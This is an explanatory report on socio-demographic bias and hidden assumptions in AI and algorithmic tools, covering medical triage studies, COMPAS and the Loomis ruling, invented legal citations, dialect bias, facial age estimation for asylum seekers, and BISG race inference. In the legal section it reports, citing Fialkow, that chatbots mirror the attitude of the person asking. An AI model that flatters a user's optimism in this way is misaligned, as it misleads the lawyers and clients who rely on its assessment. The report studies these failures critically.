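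Other associations are not written down as rules, so researchers look for them by changing only the description of the patient. The largest medical test of this kind appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that nine models in this test received 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

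The detailed effect sizes below come from *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier, smaller version of the study. It used 500 cases, each presented with 23 patient groups and in a control version that gave no socio-demographic details. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the cases, and two doctors checked 200 of them. Each model answered four multiple-choice questions about every version, giving 432,000 answers.

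| Question | Models with significant differences | An example of a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 2 of 9 | 5 more "urgent" answers per 100 cases for Black patients (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| How much testing? | 4 of 9 | 0.22 of a level more for high-income patients (Qwen 2 72B) |
| Home, observation, ward or intensive care? | 7 of 9 | 0.23 of a level more for homeless patients (Phi-3.5-mini) |
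| Does the patient need a mental-health assessment? | 9 of 9 | 84 more "yes" answers per 100 cases for homeless patients (GPT-4o) |

*Differences from the control version in the 2024 study by Omar and colleagues. Testing and treatment each had four levels.*

The figure of 84 comes from the score difference of 0.840 that Omar and colleagues report, which on a yes-or-no question means 84 more "yes" answers per 100 cases. They also describe this result as an increase of 73.3 per cent. The two figures are consistent if the scale counted "no" as 1 and "yes" as 2. The control cases would then average about 1.15, meaning that roughly 15 in 100 got a "yes", and the homeless cases about 1.99, meaning that nearly all did. A reader who didn't know the scale would take "73.3 per cent more" to mean a rise from 15 to 26 in 100.

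The effects on triage were much smaller. With all nine models combined, Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients got an "urgent" answer in only 1.5 to 1.8 more cases per 100 than the control. In one model, some groups, including Arab and Asian patients, got fewer mental-health recommendations than the control.

The 2025 version confirmed the general pattern. High-income patients more often got a recommendation for a CT or MRI scan, and low-income patients more often got no further tests. Its best-known result concerns mental health, which sources report in two ways. Mad in America's *AI Medical Advice Biased Against Marginalized People* quotes the researchers as finding that LGBTQIA+ patients got recommendations for mental health assessments six to seven times "more often than clinically indicated". *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* instead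 compares them with "other groups". The first comparison requires a judgement about which patients needed an assessment, while the second requires only a count. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, prompting reduced the bias in 67 per cent of cases for GPT-4o.

Some of the same researchers found a weaker effect in a different specialty. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, gave ten models 100 cases of stomach and bowel complaints. The odds of a mental-health referral were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients as for the control, and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. If a model referred 20 of 100 control patients, for example, it would refer about 29 of 100 Black homeless patients.

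All these models are now old, and most answered without looking up sources. OpenEvidence draws on medical journals, so one might expect it to do better. In 2026, *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity* repeated the emergency test on OpenEvidence with 100 cases and 20 patient labels.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* found that OpenEvidence's advice on triage, tests and treatment stayed consistent whatever the patient's sociodemographic label, but its advice on mental-health screening varied. The tool recommended screening in 9 per cent of responses when the case had no label, 22 to 24 per cent when the patient was transgender, 47 per cent for Black transgender women and 78 to 87 per cent for homeless patients.

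One plausible explanation is that triage and treatment have detailed published rules, which leave a model little room for its own associations, whereas deciding whether to screen an emergency patient for mental illness leaves more to judgement. That would match the police dispatch audit, where bias was concentrated in the ambiguous calls. In a preregistered analysis of 193 of the tool's written explanations, the researchers also found differences in structure and tone. A doctor who checks only that the citations are real would miss these differences.

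Associations also affect the cases that models invent, which matters if teachers use those cases to train students. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, asked two models that work through a problem before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to write American patient cases for 18 conditions. They ran ten wordings of the request 100 times on each model for each condition, which produced 36,000 cases. They then compared each racial group's share of the invented patients with its share of real ones. For the median condition, o3-mini overstated the share of Black patients by 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31, compared with 15 for GPT-4 in an earlier study. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and in 16 for DeepSeek-R1.

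A model that always describes the most typical patient would exaggerate the largest group's share of cases. That could explain the results for sex, since both models overstated the share of whichever sex had more cases. It explains the results for race less well, because Black people are a minority of patients for most common diseases. The models may have confused "more common among Black people" with "most patients are Black". If a disease is twice as common among Black people, who make up about 14 per cent of Americans, only about 25 per cent of patients will be Black. In a sample of 20 reasoning records from DeepSeek-R1, Docking and colleagues found phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no figures. They did not test whether the models would misdiagnose anyone.

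### When is a difference medically right?

Good medical advice sometimes differs between groups, so a model that gave everyone the same advice would make mistakes. For example, a woman of 30 with abdominal pain usually needs a pregnancy test before a CT scan. Doctors also test patients of some Asian ancestries for a variant of the HLA-B gene before prescribing the epilepsy drug carbamazepine, because carriers have a much higher risk of a life-threatening skin reaction.

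The 2021 kidney equation dropped race but kept sex, which affects the result more than race did. A 55-year-old woman with a creatinine of 3.6 gets an eGFR of 14.3, a quarter below the 19.1 for a man of the same age and creatinine. Using sex still requires an assumption about the individual's muscle mass. The usual defence is that women have less muscle on average and that sex is a better guide to muscle than race is. For a bodybuilder, or a transgender patient taking hormones, a doctor can rely less on this assumption by ordering a cystatin C test.

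This suggests that a tester can tell a medical reason from a stereotype by giving the model the fact that the label is supposed to stand for. For example, a tester could write two versions of the carbamazepine case that differ only in ancestry, and would expect different advice about the gene test. If the tester then adds the same negative result for the gene variant to both versions and the model still warns only one patient about this variant, its advice no longer has a medical basis. A tester can also move the label to a case where it should not matter. Being a woman of 30 is relevant to a scan of the abdomen, but not to stitches in a finger.

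Sometimes no single fact can replace the label, so the tester has to compare the size of the difference with medical evidence. Higher income is not a medical reason for an MRI scan, so even a small effect of income on testing needs an explanation. Qwen's suggestion that women needed less pain medication, reported in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, also needs an explanation.

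Screening homeless patients for mental illness is a harder case. Mass General Brigham's *Five Things to Know* (2026) estimates that three-quarters of homeless people have a mental illness, which is close to OpenEvidence's rate of 78 to 87 per cent. The 9 per cent rate for patients without a label may be too low, since roughly one in five American adults has a mental illness in a given year. So the gap between the two rates doesn't by itself prove that the tool was wrong about homeless patients.

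But patients in a group with a high rate of illness may not benefit much from screening, because many of them already have a diagnosis and may lack treatment instead. The harm from screening also depends on what it replaces. Two minutes of extra questions do little harm, while a psychiatric referral in place of a heart test could kill someone. OpenEvidence's advice on tests and treatment stayed the same, which suggests that it added screening without removing other care. The jump from under 24 per cent for transgender patients to 47 per cent for Black transgender women is harder to defend, because it would need evidence that being Black roughly doubles a transgender woman's need for screening.

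Evidence about groups can mislead too, as the kidney coefficient did even though it came from real measurements. Kusner and Loftus recommend drawing a diagram of what causes what (*The long road to fairer algorithms*, 2020, in a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood). They advise getting help from people who know the field, because data alone usually can't show which diagram is right. In the care-management case, such a diagram would show race affecting access to care, and access affecting cost. Black patients' lower costs would then be a sign of care they had not received, and a hospital that saw this would have had a reason to offer them more help.

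## How do assumptions enter legal judgements?

Courts used risk scores long before lawyers had chatbots. A score's most important assumption lies in the choice of what to predict, which is usually arrest rather than crime. With language models, problems more often come from something the user left out, such as which state's law applies.

### Risk scores for bail and sentencing

A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant will return for trial and stay out of trouble until then. At sentencing, the judge may also want to know whether the person will offend again after release. One of the best-known American tools for predicting these outcomes is COMPAS, made by Northpointe. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a ruling on the use of COMPAS in sentencing, describes the tool's inputs and outputs.

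COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Most of the information is about criminal history, with a little about things like drug use and criminal friends. The report on Eric Loomis listed 21 questions and answers about his past, which recorded 12 arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The tool then produced three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. A separate part of the report covered needs such as housing, work and drug treatment. Northpointe treated the weight of each answer as a trade secret.

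A COMPAS score shows where a defendant stands relative to a national sample, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. Wisconsin's corrections department explained that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at a young age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even with no violent offences.

Nobody has a record of every crime, so developers fit and check these tools using new arrests or charges as a proxy for reoffending. Suppose courts release 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods, and 300 in each commit another crime. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first neighbourhood, which they patrol heavily, and 30 per cent in the second. The recorded rearrest rates will be 15 and 9 per cent. A tool that predicts rearrest perfectly will rate people from the first neighbourhood as much more dangerous, although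 both groups reoffended at the same rate. Heavy policing also gives people longer arrest records, which can raise their scores when the tool uses those records as inputs.

Using arrests to measure offending is the same kind of mistake as using medical costs to find the sickest patients, but it is harder to detect. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the hospital's cost scores with blood tests and diagnoses, but courts rarely have a measure of offending that does not depend on the police. The distortion is probably smaller for serious violence, which victims tend to report, than for drug possession, which police mostly find where they search. Arrests can also overstate offending, because someone arrested by mistake may still count as a reoffender.

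### What the court decided in Loomis

Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk score, and imposed a total of six years in confinement and five under supervision. Loomis argued that the score made the sentencing unfair because its workings were secret, it described a group rather than him, and it took his sex into account.

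The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, or setting the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

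Any report that includes a COMPAS score must warn the judge about five things:

- Northpointe keeps the calculation secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk, a charge that Northpointe disputes.
- Nobody had yet checked the tool's accuracy on people in Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
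- The corrections department was the intended user, and the developer did not design the tool for sentencing.

A judge would not learn from any of these warnings that the tool is fitted to arrests rather than crimes. On secrecy, the court said that Loomis could check the 21 answers and argue against the resulting scores. That would let him catch a wrong number of arrests, but not a false assumption about what those arrests mean.

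The permitted and forbidden uses are also hard to separate. If prison is the only realistic alternative to probation, deciding that someone is too dangerous for probation means deciding to imprison them. The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the Supreme Court gave weight to this. But judges who have seen a score cannot reliably know what they would have decided without it.

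The court reasoned that a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women, because men reoffend more often. The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. The state said the tool only compared each offender with others of the same sex, while Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor.

### What a legal answer takes for granted

Whether a language model answers a legal question correctly can depend on the stage of the case. If a lawyer asks whether one shaky witness is enough to support a claim, "yes" may be right early in the case but wrong later. When an American civil court decides whether to dismiss a claim at the outset, it generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the witness's reliability hardly matters yet. Later, the plaintiff has to produce evidence, and at trial that evidence has to persuade a judge or jury.

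The answer a lawyer needs can also depend on whom the lawyer represents. A landlord's lawyer who asks about a clause in a lease wants to know whether it is enforceable, while the tenant's lawyer wants to know how to challenge it. An answer can be entirely correct and still be written for the wrong side. Fialkow adds that chatbots tend to mirror the attitude of the person asking. A lawyer who describes a case optimistically may therefore hear mostly about its strengths.

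The place and the date can reverse the answer to a legal question. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used an invented car crash that Klerman and Spamann had written for an experiment on judges. In one version, a passenger is badly hurt in Kansas while a friend is driving. Both live in Nebraska. A court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000, and Nebraska law has no limit. The friend later moves to another state, and the passenger sues there. The court must decide whether the Kansas limit applies.

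If the friend moved to Wyoming, it does, because Wyoming courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. If the friend moved to South Dakota, it probably doesn't. Courts there apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which is usually the state where both people lived.

The answer also depends on when the question is asked, because the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the limit in 2019:

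| Where the passenger sues | Under the old Kansas law | After the 2019 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| South Dakota | $750,000 | $750,000 |

*Damages for pain and suffering after the same crash in Kansas between two residents of Nebraska.*

Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment before that ruling, so their case file describes the old law. When Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 this file and asked whether Kansas had a limit, its answer was yes every time. The experiment needed the model to work from the file, but the same reliance on a colleague's memo from 2018 could give a lawyer an outdated answer.

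Naming the state does not always solve the problem. Another model in the study, GPT-4.1, received a file that named the court and contained both sides' arguments, but it applied the law of the parties' home state every time. It was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, so a tester who tried only South Dakota cases would have found no errors.

### Invented cases and misused ones

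Invented citations are the best-known failure of language models in law, but they are among the easiest to catch, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists. That check won't expose an answer based on the wrong assumption that Wyoming law applies if all the cases it cites are real.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the list had reached 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States,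 according to Vaquill, a legal software company. The list can't show what share of court filings contain invented material, because it leaves out filings in which nobody noticed it. Part of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder.

Penalties are mostly mild. The 50 newest entries in a May 2026 copy of Charlotin's list cover about two weeks. In 28 of them, the person who relied on AI had no lawyer. None of these people had to pay anything, and just over half received a warning. Another 18 entries involve lawyers, and half of those list a sum of money, from $1,000 to $17,200, with a median of $2,500. Some courts also threw out the lawyer's brief, ordered extra training or reported the lawyer to the bar. Three of the entries name professional products from LexisNexis or CoCounsel as the tool used, so paying for a specialist tool does not remove the need to check.

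Judges have made the same mistakes. In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI-related errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out that it contained false quotations and misreported the outcomes of real cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, replaced an order that named parties who had nothing to do with the case. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order. Both rulings had gone out without the usual checks. Charlotin's list records that in 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where both the prosecutor and the judge had relied on false citations, and that a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that rested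 on nonexistent authorities.

A real case cited for something it did not decide is harder to catch than an invented case. It turns up in a search with the right names and date, so a reviewer has to read the decision, separate what the court decided from what it mentioned in passing, and check that no later court has overruled it. This can take an hour, compared with a minute to look up a citation. Such a mistake can also affect later cases. Haber warns in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* that AI errors spread through the collections of old briefs that law firms reuse, and through court opinions that later opinions cite.

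The same 50 entries suggest that courts seldom catch a misrepresented case when it is the only kind of error in a filing. Fifteen entries include a misrepresented case, but in 14 of those the court also found invented material or a false quotation. Perhaps an obvious fake leads the judge to read the other citations more carefully. Or courts may blame AI only when they find a fake, since lawyers also misread cases without using AI. Either way, a filing that misuses only real cases may well be missing from the list.

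Legal research tools are meant to reduce both kinds of error by retrieving real documents before the model writes its answer. This makes invented cases less likely, but the search may return a decision from the wrong state, or the model may mistake one side's argument for the court's conclusion. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives error rates of 17 to 33 per cent for such tools, citing an article that Varun Magesh and colleagues published in 2025. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so the figures include misused cases. If errors were independent, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one faulty answer, even at the 17 per cent rate. Magesh and colleagues ran their tests in 2024, partly with questions chosen to be difficult, so today's tools may do better on routine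 work.

### Models beside human judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave models a war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant was a general who had supplied an army that committed atrocities. In some versions he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in others he mocked the court. Half of the versions came with an earlier ruling that supported the conviction, and half with one that supported overturning it.

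GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It tended to follow the earlier ruling, and the defendant's character made no measurable difference. His character did influence the judges, but the earlier ruling had no measurable effect on them. When that ruling supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while about 40 per cent of the judges did. Law students in a similar experiment behaved more like the model than like the judges.

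The judges were not necessarily wrong. The earlier ruling did not bind them, and a defendant's remorse could arguably bear on what he intended. With 31 judges spread over four versions, chance could also have affected the results.

In a more ordinary test, Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide the car crash case, varying the court, the place of the accident and which party seemed more deserving. The judges reached the legally correct answer 52 per cent of the time. In Posner and Saran's study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were each correct in all 200 runs. Five of the other six models scored between 50 and 92 per cent, and GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent because of its fixed preference for the home state's law.

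Although the judges' score of 52 per cent was close to chance, their answers showed a pattern. They applied the limit on damages in 31 per cent of cases, when the law called for it in 46 per cent. Many may have thought it unjust to take half a million dollars from a badly injured woman. The researchers' answer key also rests on the assumption that the parties' home state is the only correct choice in South Dakota cases, but Posner and Saran argue that South Dakota's flexible test lets a judge choose differently. Some of the judges' "errors" there may have been legitimate decisions.

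That defence doesn't work for Wyoming, where the rule is strict. When the accident happened in Kansas and the passenger was the more sympathetic party, only a third of the judges applied the limit as the rule required, although only about eight judges saw each version. Someone who wants judges to apply the legislature's rules as written will prefer GPT-5, but someone who expects judges to soften harsh rules may not.

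For a lawyer or judge thinking of using such a model, the bigger limitation is that the experiment gave GPT-5 a complete file. It named the court, stated where both people lived and included the full text of every authority that the parties cited. The perfect score therefore shows that GPT-5 can apply the law when there are no gaps to fill, but not what it would do with less information, such as a three-line email from a client.

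Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, whom Posner and Saran cite, found much less stable answers when they asked older models which side should win in invented disputes. Some models changed their answers to as many as half of the questions when asked again, even with the randomness setting at zero. GPT-5's consistency on one kind of case is encouraging, but it does not show how consistent the model would be on harder ones.

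### Dialect and sentencing

The general's regret and the passenger's injuries were stated openly in the files, but a model can also react to how someone writes or speaks. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this with tweets in African American English and standard American English. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". None of the tweets mentioned race.

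The researchers told the models that a tweet's writer was accused of a crime, gave the tweet as the only evidence, and measured whether "convicted" or "acquitted" was the more probable next word. "Convicted" was more probable in 68.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 62.1 per cent for standard English. In a second test, the researchers told the models that the writer had committed murder and gave them a choice between life in prison and death. The models chose death in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English.

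No court decides a case this way. A tweet about a bad dream is not evidence, and the models should have refused to answer. But this meant that any difference in the models' judgements had to come from the text's language or subject matter. The 12 model versions ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so all are now old. Larger models showed more of this hidden prejudice than smaller ones, although they were less negative when asked directly about African Americans. Training on people's ratings improved the direct answers without clearly reducing the hidden prejudice.

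Newer studies have found that models still judge people by dialect, but they measured impressions of the writer rather than verdicts:

- All 19 models in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated. Sixteen also rated the writers as less intelligent, though the difference was statistically significant for only 11.
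- Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, asked models to choose adjectives for the writers of 15 pairs of sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "lazy" for ten of the writers in African American English and three of those in standard English. Having other models criticise and revise the answers reduced the bias in all three models tested.
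- Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found a larger gap when a model rated both versions together than when it rated each separately.

The last result matters for legal work because lawyers often compare people, for example when two witnesses give conflicting accounts. These studies did not test whether current models would also convict or sentence more harshly. AI summaries are a more realistic danger than AI judges. If a model condenses police interviews and describes one witness as "evasive" and another as "cautious", the judge who reads the summary may never see the words that led to the difference.

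### The case for AI help

The strongest argument for AI in law is that human decisions vary so much. In the crash experiment, two people with identical claims could have received $250,000 or $750,000 depending on which judge they got. The Wisconsin Supreme Court defended risk scores on similar grounds, noting that without them, judges' intuition or officials' habits often settle questions such as who needs treatment and how long supervision should last. A score with known flaws can still be better than an unexamined hunch. But consistency only helps if the shared answer is right, and in Wyoming GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer every time.

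AI can also make legal work faster. Posner and Saran cite an experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues in which AI tools, including one that looked up sources, raised advanced law students' productivity on various tasks by roughly 30 to more than 100 per cent. Lawyers could spend the time saved on a first draft reading the cases it cites, though nothing guarantees that they will.

People without lawyers may gain the most from chatbots, because their alternative is often no advice. They also have the most to lose from a hidden default. A lawyer may notice that an answer assumes the wrong state, but a tenant facing eviction probably won't. The 28 people without lawyers on Charlotin's list avoided fines, but some lost arguments that mattered to them. For example, an Iowa appeals court treated one person's points as abandoned because no valid authority supported them.

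Narrower tools can remove some of these assumptions. Posner and Saran describe two chatbots that Chien and colleagues built for people on low incomes in Arizona, one for evictions and one for marijuana cases. Because each covers one state and one kind of problem, a tenant is much less likely to get California's rule by default. But the eviction chatbot still has to ask whether the landlord has already gone to court.

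## What happens when software judges a person's age, race or origin?

Most medical and legal systems get a person's age, sex or race from a form. Other software infers these from a photograph, a surname and address, or a recording of speech. Its estimates can be close on average but badly wrong for particular groups, sometimes the groups officials use it on most. Language models can also start with a label such as "Black woman, 45" and invent what that person would think or do.

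### Estimating age from a face

To build an age estimator, a developer collects many photographs of people whose ages are known. A program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and learns which patterns go with which ages. Its estimate for a new face is roughly the typical age of people in the training photographs who looked similar. This assumes that the new person has aged at the same pace as those people and that the camera and lighting were similar.

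The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average distance in years between estimated and true ages. If a program's guesses for four people are four years too high, one year too low, three years too high and exactly right, its mean absolute error is two years. The measure ignores whether guesses are too high or too low, which matters a great deal near an age limit. Suppose one program guesses 19 for every 17-year-old, while another guesses 19 for half of them and 15 for the rest. Both have a mean absolute error of two years, but the first classes all the 17-year-olds as adults and the second only half.

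The main independent tests come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, ran NIST's tests on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. They warn that overall mean absolute error can't show differences by sex and ethnicity, and that it is the wrong measure for checking whether someone is above an age limit. The lowest mean error on one set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. Errors were almost always higher for female faces, but the tests were not designed to explain why. Photo quality also affected accuracy. For people aged 18 to 24, a program from the German company Cognitec had a mean error of 2.4 years on arrest photographs and 3.1 on border photographs.

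Age estimates became more accurate in 2026 for some of the groups with the largest errors. ROC (2026), an American vendor, quotes NIST as finding that its newest program had an error of 2.5 years for West African men and South Asian women, and 2.9 years for West African women. In May another vendor, Innovatrics, reduced its error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. No program is best for everyone. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, notes that the rankings change with the age limit, the image resolution and the people in the photographs.

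Websites and shops deal with these errors by setting a "challenge age" above the legal one. A shop that may not sell alcohol to anyone under 18 might ask for identification from anyone the software estimates to be under 25. Suppose the estimates for 17-year-olds average 18, with a standard deviation of three years. Half would pass a cut-off of 18, but only about one in 100 would pass at 25. The best program in NIST's May 2026 update wrongly passed 1.7 per cent of minors at that setting. The higher threshold inconveniences customers aged 18 to 24, though most of them can show an identity card.

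### The British plan for asylum seekers

Many young asylum seekers have no identity card. When someone arrives in the United Kingdom alone and without papers and says they are under 18, immigration officers who doubt the claim have to make an initial decision about the person's age. They may treat the person as an adult only if two officers independently think that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" they are "significantly over 18". Officers refer anyone else whose age is in doubt to a local authority as a child, often for a longer assessment.

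Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, wants to give these officers an age estimate from a photograph. Its guide *Facial age estimation* (2026), published in May, states that the technology is not yet in use, that tests will run throughout 2026 and that the department aims to introduce it at the border in 2027. The department first planned to introduce it sooner, and in July 2025 a minister told Parliament that it could be fully integrated during 2026. The department has chosen Cognitec as its supplier.

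The government argues that officers have to make these decisions under pressure anyway, and that mistakes in either direction are dangerous, for example because an adult may end up living among children. The software is quick, cheap and less intrusive than the X-rays and scans that ministers had considered. Officers would still decide, and would not use it on anyone they already accept as a child. Software may also be better than people at judging age. Loughborough University's *UK Home Office to use AI age estimation on asylum seekers* cites research in which people misjudged the ages of strangers in passport-style photographs by about eight years on average, while the leading programs were off by less than three. But officers also see and talk to the person, and an average over all ages is weak evidence of who can tell 17 from 19.

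Officers make mistakes without the software too. According to POST, the British Parliament's science research office, 17 per cent of the people whom officers initially judged to be adults in the second half of 2025 turned out to be children. The true share may be higher, because some children never manage to challenge the decision.

The main objection is that the software is least reliable for the people it would most often judge. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained an internal Home Office report from April 2025 on tests of seven programs using 2.5 million images. On average, even the best supplier's program estimated that 17-year-olds were over 18. Its average error for girls from Sub-Saharan Africa was 4.6 years. People from that region were the largest group in age disputes in 2025. The report did not make clear whether this supplier was Cognitec.

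Lighthouse Reports analysed NIST's data on Cognitec's newest program. With a cut-off of 18, the program classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults in border photographs, and more than a third in the better photographs from immigration offices. It classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, compared with less than a quarter of Eastern European ones. Cognitec replied that all the programs NIST tests show such bias, and that its own program's bias was low for its level of accuracy. Real arrivals may be even harder to judge. The Home Office got poor results with photographs of about 500 people taken at first encounter, and could not tell whether the cause was the picture quality or the effects of the journey on people's faces.

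A higher cut-off would prevent most of these errors, though it would make one measure of bias, the ratio between groups' error rates, look worse. Lighthouse Reports found that a West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be misclassified at a cut-off of 18, and more than ten times as likely at 24. To see how this can happen, suppose, for illustration, that the estimates for 16-year-olds average 16.2 years in one region and 18.2 in another, both with a standard deviation of 2.5. A cut-off of 18 misclassifies 24 per cent of 16-year-olds from the first region and 53 per cent from the second. A cut-off of 24 misclassifies 0.09 per cent and 1 per cent. The ratio rises from about two to eleven, but far fewer children from either region are misclassified, so the ratio alone is a poor reason to keep the cut-off low.

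The stronger argument against a high cut-off is that it would class many adults in their early twenties as children, and they have no passport to prove their age. The software would then mostly identify people well over 24 as adults. Officers can often recognise those people as adults without it, so the software would be least useful in the difficult cases.

A child whom officers class as an adult goes into adult accommodation and the adult asylum procedure, and may face detention. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) explains that the child also loses the right to a responsible adult at the interview and a more generous benefit of the doubt. There is no right of appeal, so the only legal challenge is judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful. Jha argues that the timing is a problem in itself, because the software's age estimate would arrive before any social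 worker is involved and usually before the applicant has spoken to a lawyer.

Whether the software helps or harms children will depend on how officers react to it. An estimate of 17 could make an officer reconsider a wrong decision, while an estimate of 23 could remove a doubt that would have protected a child. Accuracy tests on photographs can't show which happens more often. The National Physical Laboratory is reviewing the Home Office's tests and trials, but Foxglove's *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026) complains that the Home Secretary refuses to publish the impact assessments. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan.

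### Inferring race from a surname and address

Age estimates feed into decisions about individuals, while race estimates more often serve to check other people's decisions for discrimination. American law generally forbids car lenders from asking about race, and many health insurers have incomplete records of it, so regulators and researchers who want to compare racial groups have to estimate it. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for health data.

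BISG starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with each surname. It then updates them with the person's address, using Bayes' rule:

*Chance of a race, given surname and place = (chance of that race given the surname × share of that race's population living in the place) ÷ the sum of the same product for every race*

Suppose 60 per cent of people with a surname are Black and 40 per cent are White, and the neighbourhood holds twice as large a share of all Black residents of the country as of all White residents:

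| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Chance given the surname | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share of the group living in the neighbourhood | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Product (per 100,000) | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Divided by the sum, 1.6 | 75% | 25% |

*A BISG estimate for one person, with two racial groups.*

The neighbourhood may still be mostly White. In a country with 40 million Black and 200 million White people, these shares come to 800 Black and 2,000 White residents. The address nevertheless raises the estimated probability that the person is Black, because the surname figures already reflect the larger White population.

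BISG assumes that surname and place are independent given race, meaning that people of the same race are spread across the country in the same way whatever their surname. Real families are not spread this way. About nine in ten Americans called Garcia are Hispanic, but many Filipinos also have Spanish surnames, and Filipinos are concentrated in places such as Daly City, California. BISG assumes that Asian Garcias are spread like Asian Americans in general, so it underestimates the chance that a Garcia in Daly City is Asian.

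Such errors can hide or exaggerate discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses 30 per cent of Black applicants and 10 per cent of White ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. BISG estimates that 75 per cent of applicants in group A and 25 per cent in group B are Black. The estimate for group B is right, but only 50 per cent of group A are Black, because Black people with the surnames in that group tend to live elsewhere. The lender therefore refuses 20 per cent of group A and 15 per cent of group B. An analyst using BISG's estimates would divide this 5-point difference in refusals by a 50-point difference in the Black share, and infer a gap of 10 points between Black and White applicants. This is half the real gap, because the Black share actually differs by only 25 points. If BISG had instead estimated that 35 per cent of group A were Black, the same method would have produced a gap of 50 points.

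Estimates of the racial gap in loan refusals can be biased even when the software's probabilities for each person's race are right. Some analysts count people as Black only if that probability exceeds a cut-off such as 80 per cent, which leaves out many Black people in mixed neighbourhoods. Those who remain live mostly in segregated neighbourhoods, where incomes are often lower and refusals more common, so the gap looks too large. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) reports this upward bias in mortgage data. Counting each applicant as a fraction, such as three-quarters Black and one-quarter White, tended to make the gap look too small.

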